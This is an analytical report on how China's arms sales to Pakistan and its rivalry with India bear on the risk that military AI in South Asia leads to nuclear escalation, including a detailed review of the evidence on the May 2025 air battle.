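# China's role in the risk that military AI in South Asia leads to nuclear escalation

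## The three nuclear rivals and what military AI means here

India, Pakistan and China are neighbours with nuclear weapons and unsettled borders. India and Pakistan have fought four wars since 1947, three of them over Kashmir, a Himalayan region that both claim. India and China fought a border war in 1962, and in 2020 soldiers from both sides died in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley. China and Pakistan are close partners, and most of the weapons Pakistan imports are Chinese. All three countries are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, mainly to find targets, sort intelligence and fly drones. Many people who study the region worry that such software could speed up or confuse a crisis until one side uses a nuclear weapon. China is part of that concern because it arms Pakistan and competes with India.

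### Arsenals and first use

Nobody outside the three governments knows exactly how many warheads they have. The most widely used estimates come from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose researchers work from what outsiders can see of each country's forces and from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the yearbook's chapter on arsenals, give these figures for January 2026:

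| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (a year earlier) | 620 (600) | 190 (180) | 170 (170) |
| For aircraft | 20 | 48 | 36 |
| For land-based missiles | 509 | 104 | 126 |
| For submarines | 72 | 12 | none yet |
| Other stored warheads | 19 | 26 | 8 |
| Promise not to use them first | Yes | Yes, with an exception | No |

China has missiles in silos and on trucks, a small force of nuclear bombers and six missile submarines. India has two types of nuclear-capable fighter, a young submarine force and a range of land-based missiles. The Prithvi-II can fly 250 to 350 km, while the Agni-V can fly more than 5,000 km and carry up to three warheads. Pakistan relies on old Mirage fighters and on missiles with ranges of 70 to 2,000 km, and it is still testing a cruise missile for submarines. Much of this hardware is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either nuclear or conventional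 warheads.

Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage, away from the launchers. China and India long did the same, but Kristensen and Korda now think China may have about 34 warheads on launchers and India about 12 aboard a single submarine that occasionally patrols. They say there is considerable uncertainty in both numbers. IMPRI, a Delhi research institute, points out in *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* that India's government has acknowledged neither the estimate nor any change of doctrine.

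China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. The US Defense Department believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it fire back before incoming missiles land. Such a launch would be compatible with the promise if the warning was correct, but if the warning was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

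*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises the short official statement in which India set out its nuclear policy in 2003. Under this policy, India will not strike first and will answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation. The exception in the table is that India reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a major biological or chemical attack, while China makes no such reservation. There is also some doubt about whether India will keep its promise not to strike first, because the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in 2019 that its future depends on the circumstances.

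Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has never published a full nuclear doctrine. India's conventional forces are much larger, and Pakistan means to deter them by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. General Khalid Kidwai, who then ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, gave the closest thing to a list of conditions around the start of 2002. He told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use the weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or pushed the country into political collapse. The 70 km Nasr missile fits the first two conditions, because a weapon with such a short range is useful mainly against Indian troops at or over the border.

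### A lopsided triangle

The three countries do not all target one another equally, as their missile ranges show fairly well. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, about 480 of China's 620 warheads belong to missiles that can fly 10,000 km or more, while Delhi is less than 4,000 km from Beijing. China built missiles with that extra range because its main nuclear opponent is the United States. The Chinese experts whom Saalman surveys also focus on the United States when they write about AI, and fear that American reconnaissance will become able to track China's mobile launchers. India is still well within reach, since China has another 100 or so warheads for the DF-26, which has a range of more than 3,000 km, and could also aim its longer-range missiles at nearer targets.

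India has to plan against both China and Pakistan. According to Kristensen and Korda, it has put more of its money over the past decade into long-range missiles that appear to be meant for China, but the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. Indian strategists call this the two-front problem, because India must prepare to fight both neighbours at once, or to fight one that is getting help from the other. Pakistan has the simplest task of the three. Even the Shaheen-III, which is not yet clearly in service, would reach only 2,750 km, far enough to cover India.

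An Indian force that looks modest compared with China's 620 warheads can look threatening to Pakistan, which has 170. India cannot easily build for one neighbour without the other noticing, and this applies to sensors and software as much as to warheads.

### The May 2025 conflict

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the region's rivers between the two countries since 1960, and on 24 April Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines. Troops traded small-arms fire across the line that divides Kashmir for most of the following two weeks. Early on 7 May India launched Operation Sindoor, attacking what it described as militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered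 Kashmir. Drone attacks and shelling followed on 8 and 9 May. On 10 May both sides widened their strikes, and that afternoon their senior operations officers agreed by telephone to a ceasefire, which President Donald Trump announced before either government did. SIPRI (2026) lists the fighting as one of six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. Kristensen and Korda call it the most significant conflict between the two countries in decades and say both took deliberate steps to keep it conventional.

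### AI, automation and networking

In this report, military AI means software, usually based on machine learning, that does military tasks such as recognising targets, combining data from several sensors, advising commanders or steering weapons. Press reports and official statements often apply the term more broadly, to include the older technologies of networking and automation. The distinction matters when judging how much AI China has given Pakistan.

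A networked weapon gets its targeting information from another source. For example, a radar aircraft can spot a target and send its position to a fighter over a data link (a radio network for sensor and targeting data), and the fighter can fire a missile without switching on its own radar. This can be devastating in combat, but it doesn't require machine learning. Western air forces were sharing target positions by data link decades ago. The Chinese data links that Pakistan's air force uses also belong in this category, unless evidence emerges that they use machine learning.

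An automated weapon follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990 that both India and China bought. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles while it searches for a target and then dives into it. The Harpy detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list and attacks the source when it finds a match. No human approves the final dive, but the Harpy uses no machine learning.

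In machine learning, a program adjusts itself until its answers fit a large number of examples, rather than following rules that engineers wrote. The clearest South Asian case is a targeting system that India used in May 2025. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, an Indian officer has said that the system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on the Pakistani army, including its radio emissions and unit movements. The officer put the system's accuracy at 94 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct answer, but it could mean that 6 of every 100 targets the system proposed were not real.

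These technologies fail in different ways. A network fails when someone jams it or the data arrive late. An automated weapon fails when it meets a situation its designers did not plan for, but they can usually find the rule responsible afterwards. A learned system can fail on a case that looks ordinary to a person, and its makers may struggle to explain why.

Much of the equipment in use falls into more than one category. Pakistan flies Turkish TB2 and Chinese CH-4 drones, and India flies Israeli Herons. A drone steered by radio from the ground is a networked machine, but it also uses AI when onboard software identifies vehicles or navigates after the signal drops. Khan (2026) reports in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that both countries are adding such functions. The Indian navy's Integrated Platform Management System is harder to classify. It puts a warship's engines,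 electrical power and damage control on one set of screens, and Saalman lists it among the places where India is probably using AI. Most of what such a system does is ordinary automation, though it may also use machine learning to find faults.

Autonomy is a separate matter from the use of AI. India told a United Nations expert group in May 2025 that a fully autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets with no human in the loop. The Harpy comes close to meeting that definition without any AI. India's targeting system uses AI, but according to the public account it only supports the people who choose the targets, so it falls well short of the definition.

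### Indian and Pakistani programmes

India's AI bureaucracy is the better documented of the two. A task force led by N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the conglomerate Tata Sons, recommended a new structure, and the defence ministry set up two bodies in 2019. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, gives direction. The Defence AI Project Agency sits under the ministry's top official for defence production. According to the law firm ELP's description of the founding order, the agency sets technical standards and procedures for AI projects, writes intellectual property policy and provides for the choice of industrial partners. According to NFAPost, a junior defence minister later told parliament that every systems laboratory in the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the state weapons developer, had started an AI group to add AI features to all its products.

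"All products" is an ambition, and the output so far varies in military importance. The ministry launched 75 AI products at a single event in 2022, according to CAPSS's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a paper from an Indian air-power think tank. Some of what the army shows in public is not for combat. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* describes an office assistant that chats, translates and drafts presentations on a closed network, and a forecasting tool that predicts landslides, floods and avalanches three to seven days ahead. Both probably use machine learning, but neither is likely to lead to war. The targeting system used in May 2025 is more serious, and CAPSS calls it India's first officially acknowledged use of AI for targeting in operations.

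After the conflict, the Indian military adopted a roadmap for using more such tools. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the ministry was in advanced talks with Sarvam AI and other Indian start-ups about a military AI centre worth 3 billion rupees (a little over $30 million). That is a small sum for a country that wants to avoid depending on foreign models.

Pakistan's best-known military AI body is the air force's Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing. Sources disagree about when it was founded. Khan relies on an August 2020 press report that the air force had established it, while South Asian Voices dates its inauguration to 2022. The army's cyber command reportedly also works on AI. Pakistan has released much less information than India about what its military AI software does.

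The fullest public display came in February 2026, when Pakistan's air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle. Dawn's *PAF successfully completes 'Golden Eagle' training exercise* (2026) reported that the air force ran it from a new command centre at its Islamabad headquarters. Associated Press of Pakistan, the state news agency, listed fighters with long-range missiles, radar aircraft, tankers, and strike drones and loitering munitions working alongside crewed aircraft. Arab Times' *Pakistan Air Force successfully conducts tech-centric training exercise* (2026) quotes the military's description of this as "artificial intelligence-enabled, network-centric operations". Nearly everything on the agency's list is a weapon or part of a network. The command centre or the drones may well have used machine learning, but the agency did not name any task that a learned system performed, so its list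 is better evidence that the air force wants military AI than that it has it.

### AI and the decision to launch

No public evidence shows AI deciding on a nuclear launch in India, Pakistan or China. Khan says so about South Asia, and adds that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for handing such decisions to machines. In India, only a political council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Pakistan leaves the decision to a committee chaired by its prime minister. China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its white paper a year later, China was vaguer, calling only for human control over "relevant weapons systems".

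AI is used elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise. In February 2025, the director of an Indian missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Kristensen and Korda write that nuclear-armed states now use AI in many of the systems through which they command their forces. Because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret, they can only assume that AI's main role is in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in targeting or advice in a crisis. Outsiders have few ways to check this assumption. When Saalman raised the subject with Indian envoys to the United Nations, they refused to discuss it.

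## What China supplies to Pakistan and what it did in May 2025

China's help to Pakistan is much more visible in the air force than in anything nuclear. In 2021 Pakistan ordered 20 J-10CE fighters and about 240 PL-15E missiles from China for roughly $1.5 billion, according to Overt Defense's *Pakistan's First Combat Use of Chinese PL-15E Missiles* (2025). These are export versions of the J-10C and the PL-15, and most accounts use the shorter names. The J-10C is a single-engine fighter. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, compares it to a modernised American F-16 in TWZ's *China's J-10C Fighter*. The PL-15 is a radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft too far away for the pilot to see. Pakistan also carries it on the JF-17 Block III, a fighter it builds jointly with China, according to Quwa's *How China Helped Build Pakistan's Air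 Power*.

The J-10C and PL-15 first saw combat in the opening hour of the May 2025 conflict. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters investigation, gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with eight Pakistani and two Indian officials. Experts cited in the investigation estimate that about 110 aircraft took part. Both air forces stayed inside their own airspace and fired across the border. The officials' account needs some caution because all ten spoke anonymously and most were from Pakistan, which did better that night.

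### The engagement step by step

A kill chain is the sequence of detecting a target, tracking it, firing, guiding the weapon and checking the result. Pakistan's kill chain on 7 May combined equipment from several countries.

| Step | Equipment | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Erieye radar aircraft; ground radars | Sweden; several suppliers |
| Hand-over | Data Link 17 | Pakistan |
| Launch | J-10C fighter with PL-15 missile | China |
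| Guidance in flight | J-10C's radar, possibly the Erieye too | China, possibly Sweden |
| Final approach | The missile's own radar | China |

Just after midnight, the positions of dozens of Indian aircraft appeared on a screen in the Pakistani air force's operations room. The air chief, Zaheer Sidhu, sent up the J-10Cs and told his staff to target India's Rafales, French-made fighters that nobody had ever shot down. A January 2026 study by the CHPM, a Swiss military history centre, credits the detection to ground radars and the Erieye, a Swedish radar mounted on a Saab 2000 airliner (reported in The Week, *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor*, 2026). Few people dispute this part of the account. Four Pakistani officials told Shah and Patel of Reuters that sensors in space also fed the network, but the Reuters report does not identify the satellites.

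This picture then had to reach the fighters. Two Pakistani officials said that Data Link 17, which Pakistan developed, connected the Chinese hardware to the Swedish aircraft. Ali (2026), writing for an air-power think tank in Islamabad, describes it as based on NATO's Link 16. The Daily Times reported that Sidhu has called the whole kill chain "homegrown". Pakistani officers have a reason to emphasise their own work, but the Swiss study also names Data Link 17.

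Many accounts nonetheless say that Pakistan's air force used a Chinese data link called the XS-3. The claim goes back to Ajai Shukla, a retired Indian colonel, who wrote in The Diplomat's *The 100-hour War* (2025) that Pakistan "is likely to have switched" to Chinese links of that type. Later writers repeated the claim without the word "likely". *How the AWACS-Guided BVR Narrative Was Built*, a critique from Quwa, a website on Pakistani defence, traced the claim from one article to the next and found no Pakistani, Chinese or Western intelligence source who had confirmed it. China's air force does use the XS-3, but it is a guess that Pakistan has it, and also a guess that Pakistan's air force used Chinese data links in combat, as is commonly said.

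The evidence for the launch is stronger. People in Indian Punjab found pieces of PL-15s, including one nearly whole missile, and US officials told Reuters in May 2025 that a J-10 had shot down at least one Rafale. China's state news agency said in January 2026 that the J-10CE had scored its first combat success, according to Arab News' *China confirms J-10CE fighter scored first combat success in May India-Pakistan conflict* (2026). China's statement adds little evidence, since China is trying to sell the aircraft.

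After launch, the missile must keep receiving updates on the target's position, because its own radar is small and works only at short range. A 200 km shot takes more than three minutes if the missile averages a kilometre a second, and a fighter moving at 250 metres a second can travel 50 km in that time. When the missile gets close enough, it switches on its radar and steers itself.

If the launching aircraft has kept its radar off, the target's warning equipment may detect only this last stage. The Swiss study concluded that Indian pilots had only seconds to react. Pakistani officials say an electronic attack had already reduced the Rafale pilots' awareness of their surroundings. Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the Rafales were not blinded, but conceded that Pakistan seemed to have disrupted the Russian-made Sukhois.

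### Who guided the missile

The main accounts differ most over how the missiles were guided in flight. Within days of the battle, *China Space News*, an aerospace trade paper, described a method that Nukta's *How Pakistan's 'ABC' combat system outsmarted the Indian Air Force* translates as "locked by A, launched by B, guided by C". Under this method, the aircraft that fires a missile need not find the target or guide the missile itself. The Express Tribune noted that the Chinese article named no Chinese weapons. *China Space News* described an idea that Chinese military planners like, and gave no evidence that Pakistan had used it in that form.

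Michael Dahm, a former US Navy intelligence officer at the Mitchell Institute, described a possible sequence for the attack in Air & Space Forces Magazine on 19 May 2025. He suggested that a ground radar may have picked up the target, that a J-10C then fired, probably at long range, and that a radar aircraft sent the missile updates over a data link. Dahm had no inside account of the battle and hedged most of these claims.

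Shah and Patel did speak to people with inside knowledge, and they make a more modest claim. They report that the J-10Cs received the Erieye's radar picture, which would have let them fly with their own radars off. The suggestion that the radars were off comes from outside experts, not from the officials. Nothing in the Reuters account requires the Erieye to have guided a missile, which is a different task from sending a pilot a radar picture.

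According to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, the Swiss study describes J-10Cs and JF-17s firing with their radars silent while targeting data from the Erieye updated the missiles. Ladwig (2026) read the same study but still classed this account as speculation in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*.

Quwa's best evidence that the fighters guided their own missiles comes from a senior Pakistani pilot, who told the aviation journalist Alan Warnes that "my radar is then locked onto the target" and feeds the missile data until the missile's own radar takes over. Fighters have guided such missiles this way for decades. Quwa adds that the J-10CE's radar probably reaches about 200 km, while Pakistan claims hits at 160 to 190 km, so the fighters may not have needed outside help to guide their missiles. Missile Matters' *Operation Sindoor* also judges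 that the J-10CE's radar has a longer range than the PL-15E. The JF-17's radar does not, so a JF-17 firing at the missile's full range would have had more use for the Erieye.

Quwa's case has some problems. Bronk thinks the export radar almost certainly lacks some of the Chinese version's modes. A serving pilot might also describe the ordinary method and keep quiet about a better one, and Warnes wondered whether the J-10s had left their radars off. Still, the pilot gave the only first-hand description in print, and the rival account requires a capability that Quwa thinks only China and the United States may have in large numbers. Most likely, the Erieye found and assigned the targets and the J-10Cs guided their own missiles, at least for some shots.

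Whether the Swedish Erieye aircraft sent commands to the PL-15 missile affects how much credit China gets. The PL-15 is Chinese, so the Erieye could hardly have done this unless Chinese engineers had helped to connect the two. The Modern War Institute at West Point says some Indian sources report joint work to make the Erieye and the Chinese fighters compatible, but it calls the evidence circumstantial.

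### Ranges and losses

Two Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the Rafale crews underestimated the export missile's range that night. The crews believed it could fly only about 150 km, so they thought they were out of reach. CAPSS (2026), the Indian air-power think tank, still listed engagement ranges among the contested facts in June 2026. Shahid (2026) repeats the Pakistani claim of hits at up to 190 km.

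| Figure | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Usual figure for the export PL-15E | 145–150 km | Modern War Institute; Shah and Patel |
| Usual figure for China's own PL-15 | About 200 km or more | TWZ; Modern War Institute |
| Shukla's estimate for the PL-15E | Over 300 km | The Diplomat |
| Longest shot, from unnamed sources in Pakistan's press | About 180 km | TWZ |
| Hits claimed by Pakistan | 160–190 km | Shahid; Quwa |
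| Shot that hit the Rafale, Pakistani officials | About 200 km | Shah and Patel |
| The same shot, Indian officials | More than 200 km | Shah and Patel |

Surprisingly, the Indian officials gave the larger figure for the shot, though a longer shot does make the loss look less like the pilots' fault. Part of the confusion arises because a missile has no single range. It flies much further when a fast aircraft launches it from high altitude at an approaching target. TWZ says Western media have reported that Pakistan received a better missile than the advertised one, which could also explain the difference between the figures.

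Pakistan claims to have destroyed six Indian aircraft that night: three Rafales, a Su-30MKI, a MiG-29 and a large drone. It says fighters shot down five and a ground-based missile the sixth. The Pakistani channel Aaj News later put the number of Rafales at four in *Serial numbers of Indian Rafale jets downed by Pakistan revealed* (2025), citing the British publication Key Aero.

The physical evidence supports a smaller number. The Swiss study found visual proof of three losses: a Rafale (serial number BS001), a Mirage 2000, and either a MiG-29 or a Su-30MKI. In RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, Bronk lists a Rafale, a MiG-29 and one or two other aircraft, one of them probably a Su-30MKI, though he had seen no definitive wreckage of these others. Christopher Clary found evidence for up to four losses in Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). France's air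 chief said he had seen evidence of three, including one Rafale. Pervaiz counts two Rafales in *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, which is more than the wreckage shows.

India has admitted losing aircraft but has not said how many or which. In August 2025 its air chief said that India had destroyed six Pakistani aircraft during the conflict (Kadidal, *Six Pakistan aircraft destroyed during May conflict, says IAF air chief*).

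The crashes of the Indian aircraft are better established than their cause. India's air force denies that any PL-15 hit its target. A retired Indian general thinks the more likely cause is the HQ-9, a long-range ground-launched missile that China also makes. Clary says friendly fire is possible too. Bronk thinks it fairly likely that the Rafale was shot down, but says it could have run out of fuel while dodging missiles.

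None of this shows that Chinese weapons are better than Western ones. Bronk infers from the missiles found on Indian soil that Pakistan fired many and that most missed. To keep the strikes limited, Indian leaders had also ordered their pilots not to attack Pakistan's air defences on the first night, and an Indian defence attaché later blamed the losses on that order. In the following days, India's BrahMos cruise missiles repeatedly got through air defences that included the Chinese HQ-9. China had therefore supplied Pakistan with a very good air-to-air missile but less impressive air defences.

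### AI in the kill chain

There is no good public evidence that machine learning was used at any step of this engagement. Shah and Patel do not mention AI, and neither does Quwa's critique. A commentary published by the Asia-Europe Institute in Malaysia calls the PL-15s "AI-guided" but gives no basis for the label. The Express Tribune's report on *China Space News* uses the term "intelligent warfare", which Chinese military writers favour and which can describe almost any modern network.

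Each step works without AI. Radar tracks have long been combined using fixed mathematical rules, and a missile can predict where a target will be from its last known speed and direction. Some component may still use machine learning, most plausibly the electronic warfare equipment, which has to recognise unfamiliar signals. But Pakistan demonstrated networking. *Review of Typical Air Combat Cases in 2025* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at a Shanghai institute, similarly ranks the integration of the whole system above the performance of any single aircraft.

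### The dispute over live Chinese intelligence

Besides selling Pakistan weapons before the conflict, China may have passed it Indian positions during the fighting. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, said that China had given Pakistan "live inputs". Shah and Patel took this to mean radar and satellite feeds, and noted that Singh provided no evidence. As his reason for the claim, Singh said that while the two armies' operations chiefs were talking by telephone, the Pakistani side knew that a particular Indian weapon was ready to fire and asked India to pull it back.

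If that is accurate, Pakistan knew something valuable, but China was not necessarily the source. Pakistan has its own radars, drones and agents, and it can listen to Indian radio traffic and buy satellite pictures. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said in May 2025 that such pictures were commercially available and that Pakistan could have got them from China or elsewhere. He and Singh could both be right if Pakistan was buying pictures from Chinese companies. In August 2026 India's opposition said that further remarks by Chauhan, who had by then left the post, contradicted Singh.

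Bronk gives the Indian claim its best outside support. After talking to officials and military personnel in several countries, he wrote soon after the conflict that Chinese help with intelligence and command had made Pakistan perform significantly better than India expected. However, the same article lists the role of Chinese satellites among the important unknowns, including whether they gave early warning and whether they relayed commands to missiles in flight. Relaying commands would mean that China had tested in combat the method it would use against the United States. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, repeated the Indian allegation alongside Pakistan's denial in its 2025 report, so the report does not independently confirm the allegation.

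Beijing has avoided a direct answer. When reporters asked about the partnership in July 2025, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it normal cooperation that "does not target any third party". That month the head of China's air force, Wang Gang, visited Pakistan. Two Pakistani officers told Reuters that he came to discuss how Pakistan had built the kill chain from Chinese equipment. If so, the trip is weak evidence that China had supplied only equipment, or equipment and some images, rather than having its own officers run the chain.

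Satellite orbits are another kind of evidence. Anyone with public tracking data can calculate when a Chinese satellite passed over an Indian air base, and the Indian space company Digantara published a satellite analysis in November 2026. But a pass shows only that the satellite could have taken an image of the base. Its camera may have been off or pointing elsewhere, and an ordinary camera sees little through cloud or at night, though a radar satellite can work in both. Orbital data also don't show whether a ground station received an image, an analyst interpreted it, and somebody in China sent it to Pakistan in time to be useful.

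China also had its own reasons to watch, since this was the first time anyone had used its best export weapons against a modern air force. Even a satellite that changed course to get a better view would therefore prove only that China was interested. Proving that China shared data with Pakistan would require something like an intercepted transmission, a document, or a Pakistani action that only Chinese data could explain.

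A satellite in low orbit crosses a given place in a few minutes and may not return for hours, so its pictures are good for finding parked aircraft, missile batteries and launchers but nearly useless for guiding a missile to a moving Rafale. Pakistan already had the Erieye and ground radars for that task. If China did send live intelligence, it probably helped Pakistan less in the air battle on 7 May than in monitoring Indian bases and launchers over the next three days.

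### Satellites and stealth fighters since the conflict

Pakistan will depend less on Chinese images in another crisis because it now has more satellites of its own. China has launched five or six Earth-observation satellites for Pakistan since January 2025 (counts differ). Only the first, PRSC-EO1, was in orbit before the fighting. Another followed in July 2025, and HS-1 followed in October. HS-1 records many narrow bands of colour, which can help distinguish real vegetation from camouflage. Pakistan says the satellites are for civilian uses such as farming and disaster relief, but their images can also show what is parked at an air base. Each added satellite also shortens the time between images of the same place. India will find it harder to prove an accusation like Singh's, since Pakistan could have learned the same thing from its own satellites.

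The aircraft are less certain. In June 2025 Pakistan's government said that China had offered it 40 J-35 stealth fighters, along with KJ-500 radar aircraft and missile defences. Pakistan's defence minister soon played down the fighter deal as media talk, and Quwa still calls the offer "apparent". The press has since reported deliveries of stealth fighters, but Pakistan would still need to train pilots and connect the aircraft to its existing network before it had a working squadron.

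The KJ-500, a Chinese radar aircraft, might change the kill chain more than the stealth fighter would. Quwa argues that a radar aircraft could truly guide Pakistan's missiles only if Pakistan bought the missile and the guiding sensor as a package, and the KJ-500 with Chinese missiles would be such a package. The Swedish and Pakistani parts of the chain would then matter less, and China would have more say over how the chain works. Quwa expects Pakistan's military to resist this and hold out for a data link that it controls.

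## How the rivalry between India and China feeds the one between India and Pakistan

Besides selling weapons to Pakistan, China affects the balance between India and Pakistan indirectly. China arms itself mainly against the United States, and India arms itself in response to China. Much of what India buys would also work against Pakistan, so Pakistan responds too, often with Chinese help, and India then faces a stronger Pakistan. If this account is right, an agreement on military AI between India and Pakistan alone would not address much of what drives them to arm.

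Most of this argument comes from writing about nuclear and conventional forces. Dalton, Zhao and Gupta (2020), in *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?*, answered questions for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, four months after the Galwan clash. Toby Dalton and Tong Zhao, who answered jointly, expected India to pull further ahead of Pakistan as it concentrated on China. They thought Pakistan could not afford to keep pace, so it might rely more on short-range nuclear weapons, and China might feel pressure to help it catch up. Rukmani Gupta, a defence analyst in New Delhi, answered separately and doubted much of this. None of the three discussed AI. Applying the argument to AI adds a first step, in which American AI alarms China, and assumes that software spreads pressure from one rivalry to the next as missiles do.

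### Why American AI worries China

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles deter others only if enough of them would survive an attack to hit back. Many are on trucks, which are hard to find because they move and because China is too large for people to study every satellite image of it. Software that recognises launchers in images would remove some of that protection.

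*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

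The 90-second figure is a Chinese estimate of what might become possible, and its effect would be smaller than it sounds, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive however quickly someone orders the launch. If the figure describes an attack on a mobile launcher, the time from decision to impact would fall from 45–60 minutes to a little over 30. A truck driving at 40 km an hour could still cover about 20 km in that time, so the attacker would need to track it continuously, and that tracking is probably the more serious threat to China.

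Chinese experts have worried about this for years. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that AI could do harm without finding every launcher if it made Chinese retaliation doubtful. The report suggested that a threatened country could attack or deceive the other side's sensors. But it also argued, more hopefully, that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about countries they distrust, and it noted that a country can harden its silos.

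In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) finds similar fears in more recent Chinese writing. Chinese analysts think AI could expose launchers on land and submarines at sea, and could improve American missile defences, which would have fewer missiles to stop if an attack had already destroyed some. Yuan also says that China's armed forces want to move from "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks, to "intelligentised" warfare, which depends on AI, and have set 2035 as a milestone for modernisation. Yuan thinks China still trails the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly.

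It's harder to say how much of China's nuclear build-up comes from fear of AI. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, according to Stanciuc, but it also has older reasons to want a larger force, including American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of the force have followed leaders' judgements about the main adversary since the 1960s. That adversary was once the Soviet Union and is now the United States. On this reading, AI makes an existing threat worse, and India has had little influence on the size of China's arsenal.

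### What Chinese military AI can do

Saalman's February 2026 inventory is the most useful public list of places where AI may have entered nuclear and related systems. It covers China, India and the United States, but not Pakistan. Some entries have much more evidence than others, as this selection shows.

| Country | System | What AI does or might do | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Jilin-1 imaging satellite | Picks out small objects | Press report from 2022 |
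| China | Taijing-4 03 radar satellite | Identifies targets quickly | Outsiders' belief |
| China | DF-26 missile | Would help it hit moving ships | Inference from its mission |
| China | Air-force research on hypersonic weapons | Predicts their flight path | Press report |
| India | Rafale fighter | Speeds up processing of images taken from the air | Reports on the French equipment |
| India | Ghatak combat drone | Autonomous flight | Still in development |
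| India | Underwater drones | Surveillance, possibly of nuclear vessels | Prototypes and plans |

In many of the other Chinese entries, AI "may" or "could" improve a weapon. Saalman found no discussion of AI in connection with China's submarine-launched missiles. Better-documented examples include contracts for software to analyse satellite images and combine data from several sensors, and AlphaWar, a wargame simulator that a Chinese company supplies to the military. The armed forces also use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support. Counting every entry as AI in a nuclear weapon would greatly overstate what outsiders know.

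The satellites matter most for India. Jilin-1 reportedly identified small objects with 95 percent precision. In the technical sense, this means that 95 of every 100 objects the software flagged were correct. It doesn't measure how many objects the software missed, which would matter at least as much to someone planning to destroy a country's launchers. Another Chinese satellite with AI reportedly tracked an American aircraft carrier in 2022. A missile truck would be harder to track, because it can park under trees or in a tunnel, while a carrier is more than 300 metres long and sits on open water.

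China aims most of this equipment at the United States, but can also use it to watch India. A satellite used to find American ships also passes over Indian air bases. According to a study Yuan cites, China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, and eventually aims to track American submarines worldwide. If China extended that network into the Indian Ocean, it could threaten India's much smaller submarine force, whether or not China intended that.

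### India plans for two fronts

Indian officials openly say they plan against both neighbours. On 27 November 2026 General N. S. Raja Subramani, the chief of defence staff, spoke about future warfare at the Vivekananda International Foundation, a Delhi think tank. According to webindia123's *Must factor China-Pakistan space connection into calculus* (2026), he said that whatever China has in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) and in satellite navigation "will be available to the Pakistanis". He wanted faster procurement so that India could "overmatch Pakistan" and close the gap with China.

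The New Indian Express' *Pakistan's space capabilities, boosted by China and Turkey* (2026) reports that Subramani made the remark about satellites in answer to a question. He gave no example of China sharing data, and a planner can sensibly assume the worst without one, so the remark is good evidence of how India plans and weaker evidence of what China does. But if India's military treats Chinese satellites as Pakistani ones when it decides what to buy, its spending already connects the two rivalries.

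In 2020 Gupta argued that China had used its military advantage in the South China Sea to gradually change the situation there, and that India had to immediately challenge any similar advance on its own border. She also thought that Pakistan and China's shared interest in Kashmir could bring them closer. In her view, a two-front war would probably combine a large conventional war against one neighbour with a more ambiguous conflict with the other, which would make it harder for India to know how to respond.

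Saalman finds that India's official papers on military AI mostly concern drones and other uncrewed systems for stopping border incursions, terrorism, illegal immigration and drug trafficking. A long 2022 report from the defence production department does not contain the word "nuclear". So the evidence that China drives Indian military AI is much stronger for border surveillance and conventional weapons than for anything in India's nuclear forces. But because India's main military borders are with two nuclear-armed neighbours, these uses are less separate from nuclear risk than they appear in the papers.

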